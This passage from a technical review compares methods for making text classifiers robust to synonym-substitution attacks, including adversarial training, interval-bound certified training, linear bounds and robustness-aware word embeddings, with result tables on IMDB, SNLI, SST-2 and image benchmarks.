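Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, search among real words. For each synonym, their attack estimates the harm of a swap as

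(v(synonym) − v(word)) · gradient of the loss

The attack makes the swap with the largest value and repeats until the label changes, altering at most a quarter of the words. It computes one gradient per step instead of running the network separately for every synonym, which made it about 20 times as fast as the next fastest attack in the paper's tests.

The adversarial training method ATFL gives equal weight to the losses on the original and the attacked text, and adds a penalty when the network's scores for the two differ. Under the strongest attack on AG News, a CNN trained with this penalty had an accuracy of 88.0%, compared with 75.0% without it.

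Wang and colleagues tested ATFL on three topic-classification datasets, but not on IMDB or SNLI. On the topic datasets, ATFL beat interval-bound training on clean accuracy and under every attack, though they ran each attack on only 200 texts. On AG News, for example, the CNN's clean accuracy was 91.8% with ATFL and 89.4% with interval-bound training.

### ASCC on IMDB and SNLI

Dong and colleagues compared ASCC with interval-bound training using two attacks. The first is the genetic search, with the same language-model filter that Jia and colleagues used. The second is PWWS, which ranks words by their influence on the prediction and replaces them one by one. They ran PWWS without the filter. Each cell gives the figure for interval-bound training first, then ASCC.

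| Task and network | Clean | Genetic attack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 81.0 / 81.7 | 75.0 / 78.2 | 69.5 / 76.2 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 76.8 / 82.5 | 64.7 / 79.0 | 59.6 / 77.1 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 79.4 / 77.2 | 75.0 / 76.3 | 72.1 / 75.1 |
| SNLI, decomposable attention | 77.1 / 76.3 | 73.7 / 74.5 | 67.9 / 72.8 |

On IMDB, ASCC did better than interval-bound training on every measure. It kept 0.7 points more clean accuracy for the CNN and 5.7 more for the LSTM. On SNLI, interval-bound training kept more clean accuracy, by 2.2 and 0.8 points, while ASCC did slightly better under attack. Adversarial training therefore does not always preserve more clean accuracy than interval-bound training. Dong and colleagues chose each method's settings for robustness, so some methods might have kept more clean accuracy with other settings.

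Dong and colleagues probably took their genetic-attack figures for interval-bound training from Jia and colleagues' paper, since the figures are identical. If so, the two methods' IMDB figures may come from different samples of 1,000 reviews. On SNLI, both papers used all 9,824 test pairs.

The interval-bound-trained CNN had 69.5% accuracy under the PWWS attack, lower than the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues certified. This would be impossible if the attack and the proof had used the same network, examples and synonym sets. But PWWS could use synonyms that the filter removes, and without the filter Jia and colleagues certified only about 66% of the development reviews.

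ASCC's accuracy also fell when the genetic attack ran without the filter, from 79.0% to 76.7% for the IMDB LSTM and from 76.3% to 72.8% for the SNLI bag-of-words model.

As another baseline in the same paper, Dong and colleagues trained an IMDB CNN on word swaps chosen with a gradient estimate, much as HotFlip does. Its accuracy under PWWS was 74.1%, higher than the 69.5% for interval-bound training. Under the genetic attack it was only 51.2%, even though the filter gave that attack fewer synonyms to choose from. Testing with PWWS alone would therefore have overestimated this network's robustness by at least 20 points.

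### The reprinted IMDB comparison

*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) includes a table comparing its growth-bound method with ATFL, ASCC and interval-bound training on IMDB. The older rows are reprinted from experiments that Yang, Wang and He (2022) ran for *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) gives the same figures to the decimal, so the later papers do not independently confirm the results. *S-GBT* defines attack accuracy over correctly classified reviews only, so its new row is not directly comparable with the reprinted ones.

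Yang and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the full test set and ran four attacks on 1,000 reviews: PWWS, the genetic attack, a particle-swarm attack and a hard-label attack. The particle-swarm attack, like the genetic one, improves a group of altered texts over many rounds. The hard-label attack uses only the network's predicted label, not its scores. Their LSTM reads each review in both directions.

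| Network and training | Clean | PWWS | Genetic | Particle swarm | Hard-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, normal | 89.7 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 17.7 |
| CNN, interval-bound | 81.7 | 75.9 | 76.0 | 75.9 | 76.6 |
| CNN, ASCC | 84.8 | 74.0 | 75.5 | 74.5 | 77.6 |
| CNN, ATFL | 85.0 | 63.6 | 66.8 | 64.7 | 72.8 |
| LSTM, normal | 89.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 8.7 |
| LSTM, interval-bound | 77.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
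| LSTM, ASCC | 84.3 | 74.2 | 76.8 | 75.5 | 79.5 |
| LSTM, ATFL | 85.1 | 72.2 | 75.5 | 74.0 | 77.7 |

Interval-bound training lowers the CNN's clean accuracy by 8.0 points compared with normal training, which agrees with the loss Jia and colleagues found. ASCC lowers it by 4.9 points and ATFL by 4.7. Training a model to resist synonym swaps therefore lowers accuracy considerably even without a proof of robustness, and only about 3 of the 8 points are specific to interval-bound training. This split depends on the method chosen for comparison, because another method in the same table, which retrains the word vectors, loses only 1.6 points.

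On the CNN, interval-bound training beats ATFL by 12.3 points and ASCC by 1.9 points under PWWS. The 1.9-point difference is about one standard error for two separate samples of 1,000 reviews. Under the hard-label attack, ASCC is ahead of interval-bound training by 1.0 point. Dong and colleagues found ASCC ahead by 6.7 points under PWWS, so the two papers differ on which of these CNNs is more robust.

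With the LSTM, ASCC beats interval-bound training by 6.7 points in both clean accuracy and accuracy under PWWS. But a user can choose the network, so it makes more sense to compare the methods using the best network for each. Interval-bound training does best with the CNN, while ASCC does about equally well with both networks.

The choice of attack hardly changes the results for interval-bound training. For the CNN, they span 0.7 points across the four attacks, compared with 3.6 for ASCC and 9.2 for ATFL. The small spread is consistent with few reviews having harmful variants that only a strong attack can find, but all four attacks could have missed the same variants.

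Yang and colleagues also report how long each method took for one pass through the IMDB training data. Interval-bound training was the fastest of the three on the CNN, taking 1 minute, compared with 2 for ASCC and 15 for ATFL. It was the slowest on the LSTM, taking 48 minutes, compared with 6 for ASCC and 22 for ATFL.

### What a certificate adds

The CNN trained with ASCC and the one trained with interval bounds have similar accuracy under attack. An attack stronger than PWWS could lower the ASCC model's accuracy below the measured 74.0%, whereas interval-bound training guarantees a minimum. Yang and colleagues do not report this minimum and mention no language-model filter, so the best guide to it is the roughly 66% that Jia and colleagues certified without the filter.

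On that basis, ASCC's true robust accuracy would have to be about 8 points below its accuracy under attack before it fell below the accuracy that interval-bound training can guarantee. In the character-swap experiment, the attack overestimated robust accuracy by far more than that, but the only attack used was HotFlip, which the network had been trained against. ASCC has been tested with several different attack searches. The evidence therefore shows that part of the interval-bound-trained CNN's robustness is proven, but not that it is more robust than the ASCC-trained CNN.

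Interval-bound training gives a proven bound on robust accuracy, but its accuracy on clean text is about 3 points lower than ASCC's. If the PWWS figures were the true robust accuracies, interval-bound training would make fewer mistakes than ASCC when more than 62% of reviews were attacked. If ASCC's robust accuracy were 65%, that threshold would be about 22%. Without a proof for ASCC, a user cannot calculate the actual threshold and has to decide how much to trust the attacks.

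A high certified accuracy does not by itself justify the loss of clean accuracy either. Dong and colleagues also tested the classifier described earlier that merges all linked synonyms, and so treats "good" and "bad" as the same word. Its clean and robust accuracies on IMDB were both 71.3%. Its robust accuracy was higher than interval-bound training could certify without the filter, but its clean accuracy was about 10 points lower.

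A certificate can also give information about an individual text, but it applies to the text the classifier receives, which an attacker may already have changed. The original is not always among the variants of the changed text, because one word can be among another's eight nearest neighbours without the reverse being true. To rule out an earlier attack, the proof would have to use synonym sets in which every substitution can be reversed.

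Exhaustively checking the shorter SNLI hypotheses could establish how robust ASCC is on them, but Dong and colleagues report only attack results.

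## Loose bounds and how training compensates for them

A more precise proof would recover very little for the IMDB CNN, but imprecise bounds may still account for part of its 8-point loss in clean accuracy. Interval-bound training changes the weights until the bounds are narrow enough, and the resulting weights may classify less accurately.

### How intervals lose the link between activations

The box around a synonym set is one source of looseness. Another is inside the network, where IBP gives each activation its own interval without accounting for how some activations rise and fall together.

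Take an invented network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden units that compute the same thing:

h₁ = h₂ = ReLU(x + 1), output = 1 + h₁ − h₂

A positive output means the correct class. The two units always cancel, so the output is 1 for every x. IBP gives each unit the interval from 0 to 2. It computes the lower limit of the output from the smallest h₁ and the largest h₂, which gives 1 + 0 − 2 = −1. The upper limit is 1 + 2 − 0 = 3. The proof fails because this interval includes negative numbers, even though the output could only reach −1 if x were −1 for one unit and 1 for the other.

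Multiplying both output weights by 0.4 changes the output to 1 + 0.4h₁ − 0.4h₂. This is still always 1, but its interval shrinks to between 0.2 and 1.8, so the proof succeeds. Any weight below 0.5 would also work.

The smaller weights don't reduce accuracy here because the difference between the two units carries no information. Suppose instead that the first unit also receives a signal s from a word without synonyms, so that h₁ = ReLU(x + 1 + s), where s is 1 in positive reviews and 0 in negative ones. The difference h₁ − h₂ then equals s, and a network can classify every review correctly by comparing it with ½. But IBP's bounds on the difference are −1 and 3 for a positive review and −2 and 2 for a negative one. Both intervals contain ½, and rescaling the weights doesn't change that. Training has to find a unit that responds to s and not to x, or lose accuracy by ignoring the signal.

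Interval-bound training favours small weights and penalises computations in which large quantities cancel. A normally trained network can use such computations freely, so attempts to prove its robustness with interval bounds fail. Training with interval bounds makes the proofs succeed, but it lowers clean accuracy when it removes useful computations.

### Evidence that training tightens the bounds

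The results on IMDB fit this explanation. The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is 34.9 points for the CNN trained with data augmentation and 0.8 points for the one trained with interval bounds. Jia and colleagues used the same architecture, synonym sets and proof for both, so the narrow gap must come from the weights. Huang and colleagues likewise found that interval bounds were very loose on SST-2 except for networks trained with them. Even when the gap is narrow, the intervals can still be wide on reviews where the network has a large margin, because a proof only requires the correct class to be ahead in the worst case.

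Image classifiers show the same pattern more strongly. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) compared training methods on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, against an attacker who can change every pixel value by up to 2/255 of its range. Their IBP-trained network had an accuracy of 56.1% under attack and a certified accuracy of 56.0%. An adversarially trained network reached 72.4% under attack, but its certified accuracy was about zero. Even a verifier much more precise than IBP, given 1,000 seconds per image, could not certify any of the first ten images.

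Clean accuracy in this image experiment was 91.3% with normal training, 88.7% with adversarial training and 67.5% with interval bounds. Training for robustness to the attack thus lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, and making robustness provable with interval bounds lowered it by another 21.2. On IMDB, by contrast, only about 3 of the 8 lost points are specific to interval bounds when ASCC is the comparison. The large losses in image classification are therefore a poor predictor of the loss on text, even if the mechanism is the same.

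Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, deliberately loosened the bounds, again on images. They trained a small convolutional network to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and widened each interval by a fixed amount ω at both ends before every ReLU. They used the widened intervals in training and in the proofs.

| Widening ω | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
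|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy on MNIST (%) | 85.4 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 73.4 | 45.4 | 13.4 |

Training compensates for the extra looseness up to a point. Certified accuracy falls by only 5.4 points as ω grows from 0.01 to 1, then drops almost to the level of guessing as ω grows further. Jovanović and colleagues give no clean accuracies for this experiment, so the results show that looseness limits what training can achieve, but not how much it lowers clean accuracy.

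### The network underfits its training data

If interval-bound training rules out useful computations, the network should fit even its training data poorly. Jia and colleagues found this on IMDB. Their interval-bound-trained CNN classified only 86% of the unmodified training reviews correctly, although large networks can often fit their training data almost perfectly. Its test accuracy was 81%, compared with 89% for the normally trained CNN. Even if it did as well on new reviews as on its training reviews, it would still be 3 points behind.

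The training objective alone does not explain these errors. The worst-case loss is never below the loss on the unmodified review, so both losses are high when the network gets a review wrong, and correcting the error would reduce both. Clean accuracy and provability compete only because training fails to find weights that work for all the reviews at once. However, certified accuracy determined when training stopped, and longer training might have raised accuracy on the training reviews.

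Jia and colleagues suggest that the model may underfit because the many substitutions act like noise in the training data, though they point out that a large enough network should be able to fit the training set anyway. They made the CNN deeper and wider, but it still underfit. Better optimisation or tighter bounds might help, but they left both to later work.

Training reviews almost never conflict in the way that would best support the explanation from noise. Two reviews with opposite labels conflict when they share an allowed variant, because no classifier can label that variant correctly for both. The reviews would need the same number of words and a shared synonym at every position, which is very unlikely in texts of a couple of hundred words. Some classifier could therefore correctly label every variant of nearly every training review. It might still do badly on new reviews, but underfitting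 on the training set needs another explanation.

Intervals do not rule out such a classifier in principle either. Jovanović and colleagues cite a theorem by Baader and colleagues (2020) that networks certifiable with IBP can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable network of some size exists, so it does not imply that a CNN that averages its results over the review is flexible enough, or that training will find the right weights.

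### The order in which training introduces the worst case

An experiment by Jia and colleagues shows that the search for model weights matters a great deal. Their training starts with easy conditions. They multiply the distance from the original word's vector to each side of its synonym box by a factor ε, which they raise steadily from 0 to 1, so the box grows from the original word alone to its full size. Over the same period they raise κ, the weight of the worst-case loss, from 0 to 0.8. This phase lasts 40 passes through the IMDB training data for the bag of words and the CNN, and 20 for the LSTM. Training then continues with ε and κ fixed at their final values.

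They repeated the training with ε, κ or both fixed at their final values from the start. The table gives certified accuracy in percent on 1,000 IMDB development reviews.

| Schedule | Bag of words | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raised gradually | 68.8 | 72.5 | 62.5 |
| Full box size from the start, κ raised | 46.6 | 67.6 | 43.7 |
| Full κ from the start, box size raised | 69.8 | 74.5 | 63.0 |
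| Both at full value from the start | 66.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 |

Starting with the full box while κ rises reduces certified accuracy by 22.2 points for the bag of words, 4.9 for the CNN and 18.8 for the LSTM. All three networks score slightly higher when training starts with the full κ than with the gradual schedule.

In the last row, where both values are at their maximum from the start, the bag of words loses only 2.5 points and the LSTM 0.5, so the boxes do not always have to grow slowly. The very large losses occur only when the boxes start at full size and κ starts at zero. This is likely because the network first trains almost normally when κ is near zero, and develops weights for which the full-size bounds are extremely loose. When the worst-case loss later counts for more, training has to undo much of what the network has learned. A high κ from the beginning would prevent such weights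 from developing. This explanation fits the CNN less well, because the CNN scores lowest with both values at their maximum.

By the end of training, all four schedules minimise the same loss on the same architecture. Yet one schedule trained the bag of words to certify 68.8% of the reviews, while another reached only 46.6%. Imperfect optimisation can therefore lower certified accuracy by many points, and even the best schedule in the table may not have found the best weights. Jia and colleagues report only certified accuracy here, so the schedule's effect on clean accuracy is unknown. Their main results come from the schedule that raises both values, although a fixed κ gave the CNN 2 more points on these reviews, a difference small enough to be partly chance.

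### Linear bounds on SST-2

Jia and colleagues' other suggestion was to tighten the bounds. The usual way to do this is to bound each activation by linear functions of the input instead of by two fixed numbers. If two activations depend on the same input, their linear functions contain the same terms, and these cancel when the network subtracts one activation from the other.

In the invented network with h₁ = h₂ = ReLU(x + 1), the number inside ReLU is never negative, so both units equal x + 1 exactly. Their difference is zero, and a linear method finds the exact output of 1. If the constant is 0.9 instead of 1, the number z = x + 0.9 runs from −0.1 to 1.9 and ReLU has a bend inside this range. One common relaxation then uses two parallel lines:

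0.95z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.95z + 0.095

Subtracting one unit from the other removes the terms with z, which leaves an output between 0.905 and 1.095. IBP gives −0.9 to 2.9.

Linear methods improve less on IBP when less cancels out. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi et al., 2020) works through an example network with two inputs and two hidden layers. IBP bounds its output between −56 and 32, and the paper's tightest linear method bounds it between −42 and 24.3. The true range is −33 to 18.9, which can be calculated by hand for a network this small.

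Xu and colleagues also adapted linear bounds to synonym swaps. The final lower bound on a score has the form

b + W₁·e(word₁) + W₂·e(word₂) + …

where e(word) is the vector of a word and the W are fixed coefficients. Every word contributes separately, so the worst variant within a perturbation budget is the one that makes the most damaging swaps, up to the permitted number. They find it with a short recursion that moves through the sentence and, for each number of swaps used so far, keeps the lowest total. The recursion uses the vectors of actual synonyms, so this last step needs no box.

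They tested the method on SST-2 with an LSTM and a small transformer, in which every word can draw on information from every other word. They used the synonym sets of Jia and colleagues and allowed up to six swaps. One variant of certified training used only intervals. The other started with linear bounds for the output and intervals for the earlier layers, then shifted gradually to intervals alone during the first 10 of 25 passes through the data. The certified figures for normal training come from the best of the three proof methods they tried, while those for certified training are averages over five runs.

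| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, six swaps |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, normal | 84.9 | 0.6 |
| LSTM, intervals | 79.8 | 76.2 |
| LSTM, linear bounds at first | 79.4 | 76.6 |
| Transformer, normal | 82.0 | 38.7 |
| Transformer, intervals | 78.4 | 76.6 |
| Transformer, linear bounds at first | 78.5 | 77.4 |

Linear bounds recover almost none of the lost clean accuracy. The transformer initially loses 3.6 points with intervals and 3.5 with linear bounds, while the LSTM loses 5.1 and 5.5. Certified accuracy rises by 0.8 points for the transformer and 0.4 for the LSTM with linear bounds. Part of this gain may come from the proof rather than the training, because Xu and colleagues also used linear bounds to certify the networks trained with them. For the LSTM, the difference is much smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which is about 1.5 points.

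For the normally trained transformer, linear bounds certify 38.7% of the sentences and IBP certifies 0.6%. Looseness is only one reason for this difference. The linear proof covers at most six swaps, but the IBP proof has to cover swaps of every word at once because Xu and colleagues had no way to limit the number of swaps in IBP for these networks.

Training in these experiments still ended with pure intervals, but Xu and colleagues also did single runs that kept the linear bounds until the end, with a training budget of one swap. Clean accuracy in those runs was 79.2% for the transformer and 81.7% for the LSTM, compared with 78.7% and 81.3% for interval training in the same part of the experiment. The networks gained at most half a point, even though withstanding one swap is a much easier task than withstanding all possible swaps. Against six swaps, their certified accuracy was 73.9% and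 72.0%, which is 3.0 and 6.2 points below interval training.

Differences of half a point are too small to establish from single runs. Interval training does not use the budget, so its one-swap and six-swap versions should be the same procedure, yet the LSTM's clean accuracy is 81.3% in one and averages 79.8% in the other. A large recovery of clean accuracy would still have been visible, but there is none in either network.

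### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

On images, training with tighter bounds alone usually makes the result worse. Jovanović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network with five kinds of bounds. They measured tightness separately, by how much each kind could certify on one normally trained network over a range of attack strengths.

| Bounds | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training, MNIST images (%) |
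|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 |

IBP has the loosest bounds, yet none of the tighter methods consistently beat it across four image datasets. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), a later paper on the same paradox, reports that IBP also leads in clean accuracy.

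If training always found the best weights, hBox could not do worse than IBP, because its bounds are never looser. For any given weights, hBox certifies at least as many examples as IBP does. Jovanović and colleagues therefore look for the cause of hBox's worse results in gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest at the current point. They identify two properties that interfere with this search.

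The first is discontinuity, which a slight variation of the invented network shows. Let both hidden units equal ReLU(x + w), where training can change w. hBox uses a linear function when the ReLU's input range doesn't contain its bend, and a plain interval otherwise. For w between −1 and 1, this gives the output 1 + h₁ − h₂ a lower limit of −w. At w = 1 the bend leaves the range and the limit jumps to 1, which is exact. Gradient training that starts at w = 0.5 to raise the lower limit will reduce w, moving it away from the value where the bounds become exact, because the gradient doesn't reflect the jump. CROWN also has jumps because it switches between two lower bounds for ReLU.

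The second property is sensitivity, the complexity of the formula that links the weights to the bounds. With IBP, the output bounds are piecewise linear as the first layer's weights move along a straight line. With DeepZ or CROWN, the bounds are ratios of polynomials whose degree can reach 2 · 3ᴮ · Mᴮ⁺¹, where M is the number of units per layer and B grows with depth. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each, B is 1 and the degree can reach 60,000. The actual degree may be lower, but functions of this kind can have many local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck.

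Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the tighter methods by changing one property at a time. Removing the jumps usually made the bounds looser or introduced new jumps, and no modified version outperformed IBP. However, they confirmed that combining two kinds of bounds during training often beats plain IBP on images. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes up to 8/255, a hybrid of this type used by Xu and colleagues raised the clean accuracy of a seven-layer CNN from 42.1% to 46.3% and its certified accuracy from 30.4% to 33.4%.

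Mao and colleagues later did better with IBP on the same image task, reaching 48.5% clean and 35.3% certified accuracy by using improved initial weights, an extra penalty that stabilises the bounds, and careful tuning. Their stronger verifier may account for some of the certified gain. Most of these techniques date from 2021, after Jia, Huang, Xu and their colleagues ran the IMDB, SNLI and SST-2 experiments described so far, so those experiments may overstate how much clean accuracy interval training has to give up.

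### Losses that mix attacks with intervals

Recent work on images trains on an estimate of the worst-case loss that can be too low, rather than tightening the bounds. Such an estimate cannot certify robustness, but it restricts the weights less than a valid bound does. After training, a separate, valid verifier provides the proofs.

Mao and colleagues compared several of these methods. SABR first runs an attack to find a harmful point in the allowed region and then applies IBP to a small box around that point instead of the whole region. TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest, so that the overestimate from the intervals and the underestimate from the attack partly cancel. MTL-IBP, which belongs to a family of losses that interpolate between the two approaches, mixes the losses directly:

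(1 − τ) × loss under attack + τ × worst-case loss from IBP

It resembles the objective of Jia and colleagues, with the loss on an attacked input in place of the loss on the unmodified one.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 images for two sizes of pixel change. Each cell gives clean, attack and certified accuracy in percent. A normally trained model has a clean accuracy of 91.3%.

| Training | Changes up to 2/255 | Changes up to 8/255 |
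|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 88.7 / 72.4 / about 0 | 78.7 / 35.9 / about 0 |
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.1 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.5 / 35.3 |
| SABR | 77.9 / 65.6 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 36.1 / 35.3 |
| TAPS | 74.4 / 62.6 / 61.3 | 50.0 / 35.7 / 35.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 67.7 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 36.0 / 35.4 |

On images, MTL-IBP recovers 11.3 of the 23.8 points of clean accuracy that IBP loses for the smaller changes, and it certifies 8.4 points more than IBP. For the larger changes, it recovers 5.8 of 42.8 points and certifies about the same share as IBP. So much of the loss from interval training is avoidable when the allowed changes are small, but most of it remains when they are large.

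The less restricted networks are also harder to prove robust. At 2/255, the gap between attack and certified accuracy is 0.1 points with IBP and 3.3 points with MTL-IBP, even with the strong verifier. This agrees with the invented example, in which larger weights produced wider intervals.

Mao and colleagues also warn against relying on published comparisons. In earlier papers, MTL-IBP led IBP by 10.4 points in certified accuracy at 2/255, but the lead shrank to 8.4 points once Mao and colleagues tuned both methods and tested them in the same way.

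There seem to be no published results for SABR, TAPS or MTL-IBP on synonym substitution, although recent or small experiments may exist. Mao and colleagues write that existing certified training algorithms address only attacks that change each input number by a limited amount. This is true of the methods they compare but overlooks the earlier work on text.

SABR and MTL-IBP could be adapted to text by using the adversarial point that ASCC finds, either as the centre of SABR's small box or to compute MTL-IBP's attack loss. The certification step would be harder to adapt. Image verifiers gain precision by splitting a problem into many smaller cases, and it is unclear how well this would work for a review with 10³¹ variants. Certifying the trained networks with IBP alone would be fast but could lose much of the benefit of this training.

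The possible gain in clean accuracy on IMDB is also smaller than on images. In the image experiment at 2/255, MTL-IBP closed about half of the gap between IBP and adversarial training. For the IMDB CNN, the gap between interval-bound training and ASCC is 3.1 points, so closing half of it would recover about 1.5 of the 8 points. This is a rough guess, because the proportion may not carry over from images to film reviews.

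## Word vectors: fixed, transformed and trained for robustness

The size of the input box in text depends on where the word vectors lie, whereas in image classification it is fixed by the permitted change to each pixel. A designer can therefore shrink the box in text by moving the vectors, while still allowing the attacker every synonym. Better word vectors have raised certified accuracy by about 8 points on both IMDB and SST-2, while linear bounds added less than 1 point on SST-2.

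### How the first box affects all later intervals

An affine layer multiplies the radius of its input intervals by the absolute values of its weights, and ReLU never widens an interval. In a network with K affine layers and ReLU between them, the radius of the output therefore obeys

r_K ≤ |W_K| · … · |W₂| · |W₁| · r₀

where r₀ is the radius of the input box. Halving r₀ halves this limit. Later layers add looseness of their own by treating linked activations as independent, but the amount they can add also depends on the widths they receive.

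The inequality assumes fixed weights. If all word vectors shrink by half and training doubles the weights of the first layer, that layer's outputs and the bounds on them stay the same. A narrower box helps only if it is narrower relative to the distances between words that the classifier has to tell apart.

The position of the box in the network also matters. Suppose two synonyms have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a layer computes (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) and then applies ReLU. The first word gives (1, 1). The second gives (1, −1), which ReLU turns into (1, 0). In a box around these two results, the first coordinate is always 1 and the second ranges from 0 to 1.

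Drawing the box first gives a square from 0 to 1 in both coordinates. Over this square, the sum runs from 0 to 2 and the difference from −1 to 1, so after ReLU the limits are 0 and 2 for the first coordinate and 0 and 1 for the second. The two words have the same sum, but the box around their original vectors also contains points with other sums. If the classifier needs a sum above ½, the proof therefore fails, whereas it succeeds when the box is drawn after the transformation.

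Both orders give the same output for every real text, so the better bounds cause no loss of clean accuracy for a given set of weights. The method works only while the network processes each word separately, because each position then has at most nine possible words to run through the layer. Once a convolution combines three neighbouring positions, there can be 729 combinations, and the number grows as later layers combine more words.

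### A learned layer before the box

Jia and colleagues put a trainable layer between the public word vectors and the box. The layer multiplies each word's 300 numbers by a learned matrix, adds a constant vector and applies ReLU. Because it trains on the worst-case loss along with the rest of the network, it can learn to rotate the vectors so that a box fits closely around each synonym set.

For the IMDB CNN, Jia and colleagues also tried using the public vectors directly, and keeping the layer but drawing the box before it. Neither alternative produced a CNN with more than 52.2% certified accuracy on the development set. The full design, which draws the box after the layer, certified about 66% of the development reviews without the language-model filter, and 72.5% of 1,000 of them with it. They do not say whether the 52.2% includes the filter, so the gain from drawing the box after the layer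 is somewhere between 14 and 20 points.

The second alternative can compute exactly the same functions as the full design, so its lower score must come from the bounds and their effect on training. Neither alternative has a published clean accuracy, so it is unclear how much the placement affects accuracy on unmodified reviews.

For each word with synonyms, Jia and colleagues also divided the width of the box in each coordinate by that coordinate's standard deviation across the vocabulary, then averaged the results. Shrinking all vectors equally does not improve this measure. With interval-bound training, the layer gave 78.2% of these words a narrower box than the public vectors did, compared with 54.5% with normal training. The other architectures showed the same pattern, but these percentages do not measure how much narrower the boxes became.

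A single matrix for the whole vocabulary cannot always bring synonyms together while keeping opposites apart. Suppose the difference between the vectors of "film" and "movie" is the same as the difference between those of "good" and "bad". The two differences remain equal after multiplication by any matrix, so a matrix that merges the synonyms also merges the opposites. The ReLU after the matrix can affect the pairs differently, but only if they lie in different parts of its range. Adjusting each word's vector separately avoids this problem.

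### Counter-fitted vectors

Ordinary word vectors reflect the contexts in which words occur, and opposites such as "good" and "bad" often occur in similar contexts. Counter-fitting adjusts each word's vector to pull listed synonyms together and push listed antonyms apart. Jia and colleagues used counter-fitted vectors to choose their synonym sets, but their networks took ordinary vectors as input, in which the same synonyms may lie further apart.

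Huang and colleagues repeated their SST-2 experiments using counter-fitted vectors in the network itself, again keeping them fixed during training. The share of sentences that IBP could certify rose most, by 33.2 percentage points, with normal training and a budget of one swap. Accuracy under attack and exhaustively verified accuracy also rose, so the networks became more robust as well as easier to certify. The IBP-trained network improved in both exact robustness and certified accuracy.

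Clean accuracy fell by an amount that Huang and colleagues call mild and show only in graphs. Their setting also favours counter-fitting, because the same paraphrase database supplied synonym pairs for adjusting the vectors and for the attack. Counter-fitting had therefore already moved the vectors closer together within many of the pairs that the attacker could swap.

### The EIBC loss

*Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) trains the word vectors to make the boxes small. It builds on a loss from Yang and colleagues that pulls each word towards its synonyms and pushes it away from randomly chosen words.

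The new loss is the Embedding Interval Bound Constraint (EIBC) triplet loss. Its first term measures the box around a word x. In each coordinate j, it takes the largest distance between x and any word s in its synonym set S, and then adds up the coordinates:

D(x) = Σⱼ max_{s in S} |vⱼ(x) − vⱼ(s)|

The second term keeps unrelated words apart. It uses M words n₁ to n_M, drawn at random from the vocabulary, and the distance d, which is the sum of the absolute differences between two vectors:

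loss(x) = D(x) − (1/M) Σᵢ min(d(x, nᵢ), α) + α

The cap α stops training from pushing a random word further away once it is far enough. Without the cap, training could keep lowering the loss by moving unrelated words further apart. Wang and colleagues set α to 10 and M to the size of the largest synonym set.

In the earlier example, "great" lies at (1.0, 0.2), "superb" at (0.6, 0.8) and "fine" at (0.4, 0.4). The largest difference between "great" and a synonym is 0.6 in each coordinate, so D is 1.2. Suppose α is 2 and the only random word is "ticket" at (1.5, 0.7). Its distance from "great" is 1.0, so the loss is 1.2 − 1.0 + 2 = 2.2. Training can reduce this by pulling the synonyms together or by pushing "ticket" away. If "ticket" were at (2.5, 1.2) instead, its distance would be 2.5, which is above the cap of 2. The loss would then be 1.2, and only a smaller box could reduce it.

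Adding up the coordinate differences between word vectors suits interval bounds because an affine layer also adds up interval widths, weighted by the size of its weights. Wang and colleagues also tried Euclidean distance and the largest difference in any single coordinate. Combining EIBC with interval-bound training on IMDB, they certified 84.78% of reviews with the sum, 81.47% with Euclidean distance and 60.60% with the largest difference. Part of the last drop may come from the cap on how far training pushes random words apart, which they report as 10 in all experiments. Across 300 coordinates, a summed distance of 10 averages only about 0.03 per coordinate, whereas the largest-difference version pushes random words apart until a single coordinate differs by 10.

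### Training with EIBC

Wang and colleagues used EIBC in two ways. In the first, they trained only the word vectors for 20 passes through the data, then froze them and trained the rest of the network normally for one pass. In the second, they trained the vectors with EIBC and the network with interval bounds at the same time. On IMDB this took 30 passes, half as many as their interval-bound training without EIBC. The box size and the weight of the worst-case loss rose from 0 to 1 over the first 20 passes.

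Their network is a CNN with filters two, three and four words wide. As in the networks of Jia and colleagues, a linear layer before the convolution can reshape the synonym sets. For SST-2 they tested on the development set of about 870 sentences. The certified figures are medians of five runs. The attack figures come from the genetic search on 1,000 randomly chosen reviews. All figures are percentages.

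| Training | Certified, IMDB | Certified, SST-2 | Genetic attack, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval-bound | 76.73 | 69.15 | 74.9 |
| EIBC, then normal | 72.37 | 66.86 | 77.1 |
| EIBC with interval-bound | 84.78 | 76.95 | 86.1 |

EIBC adds 8.1 points to interval-bound training on IMDB and 7.8 on SST-2. The baseline is Wang and colleagues' own implementation, which scores higher than the figure they list for Jia and colleagues' CNN. The gain on SST-2 is more than three times its standard error of about 2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

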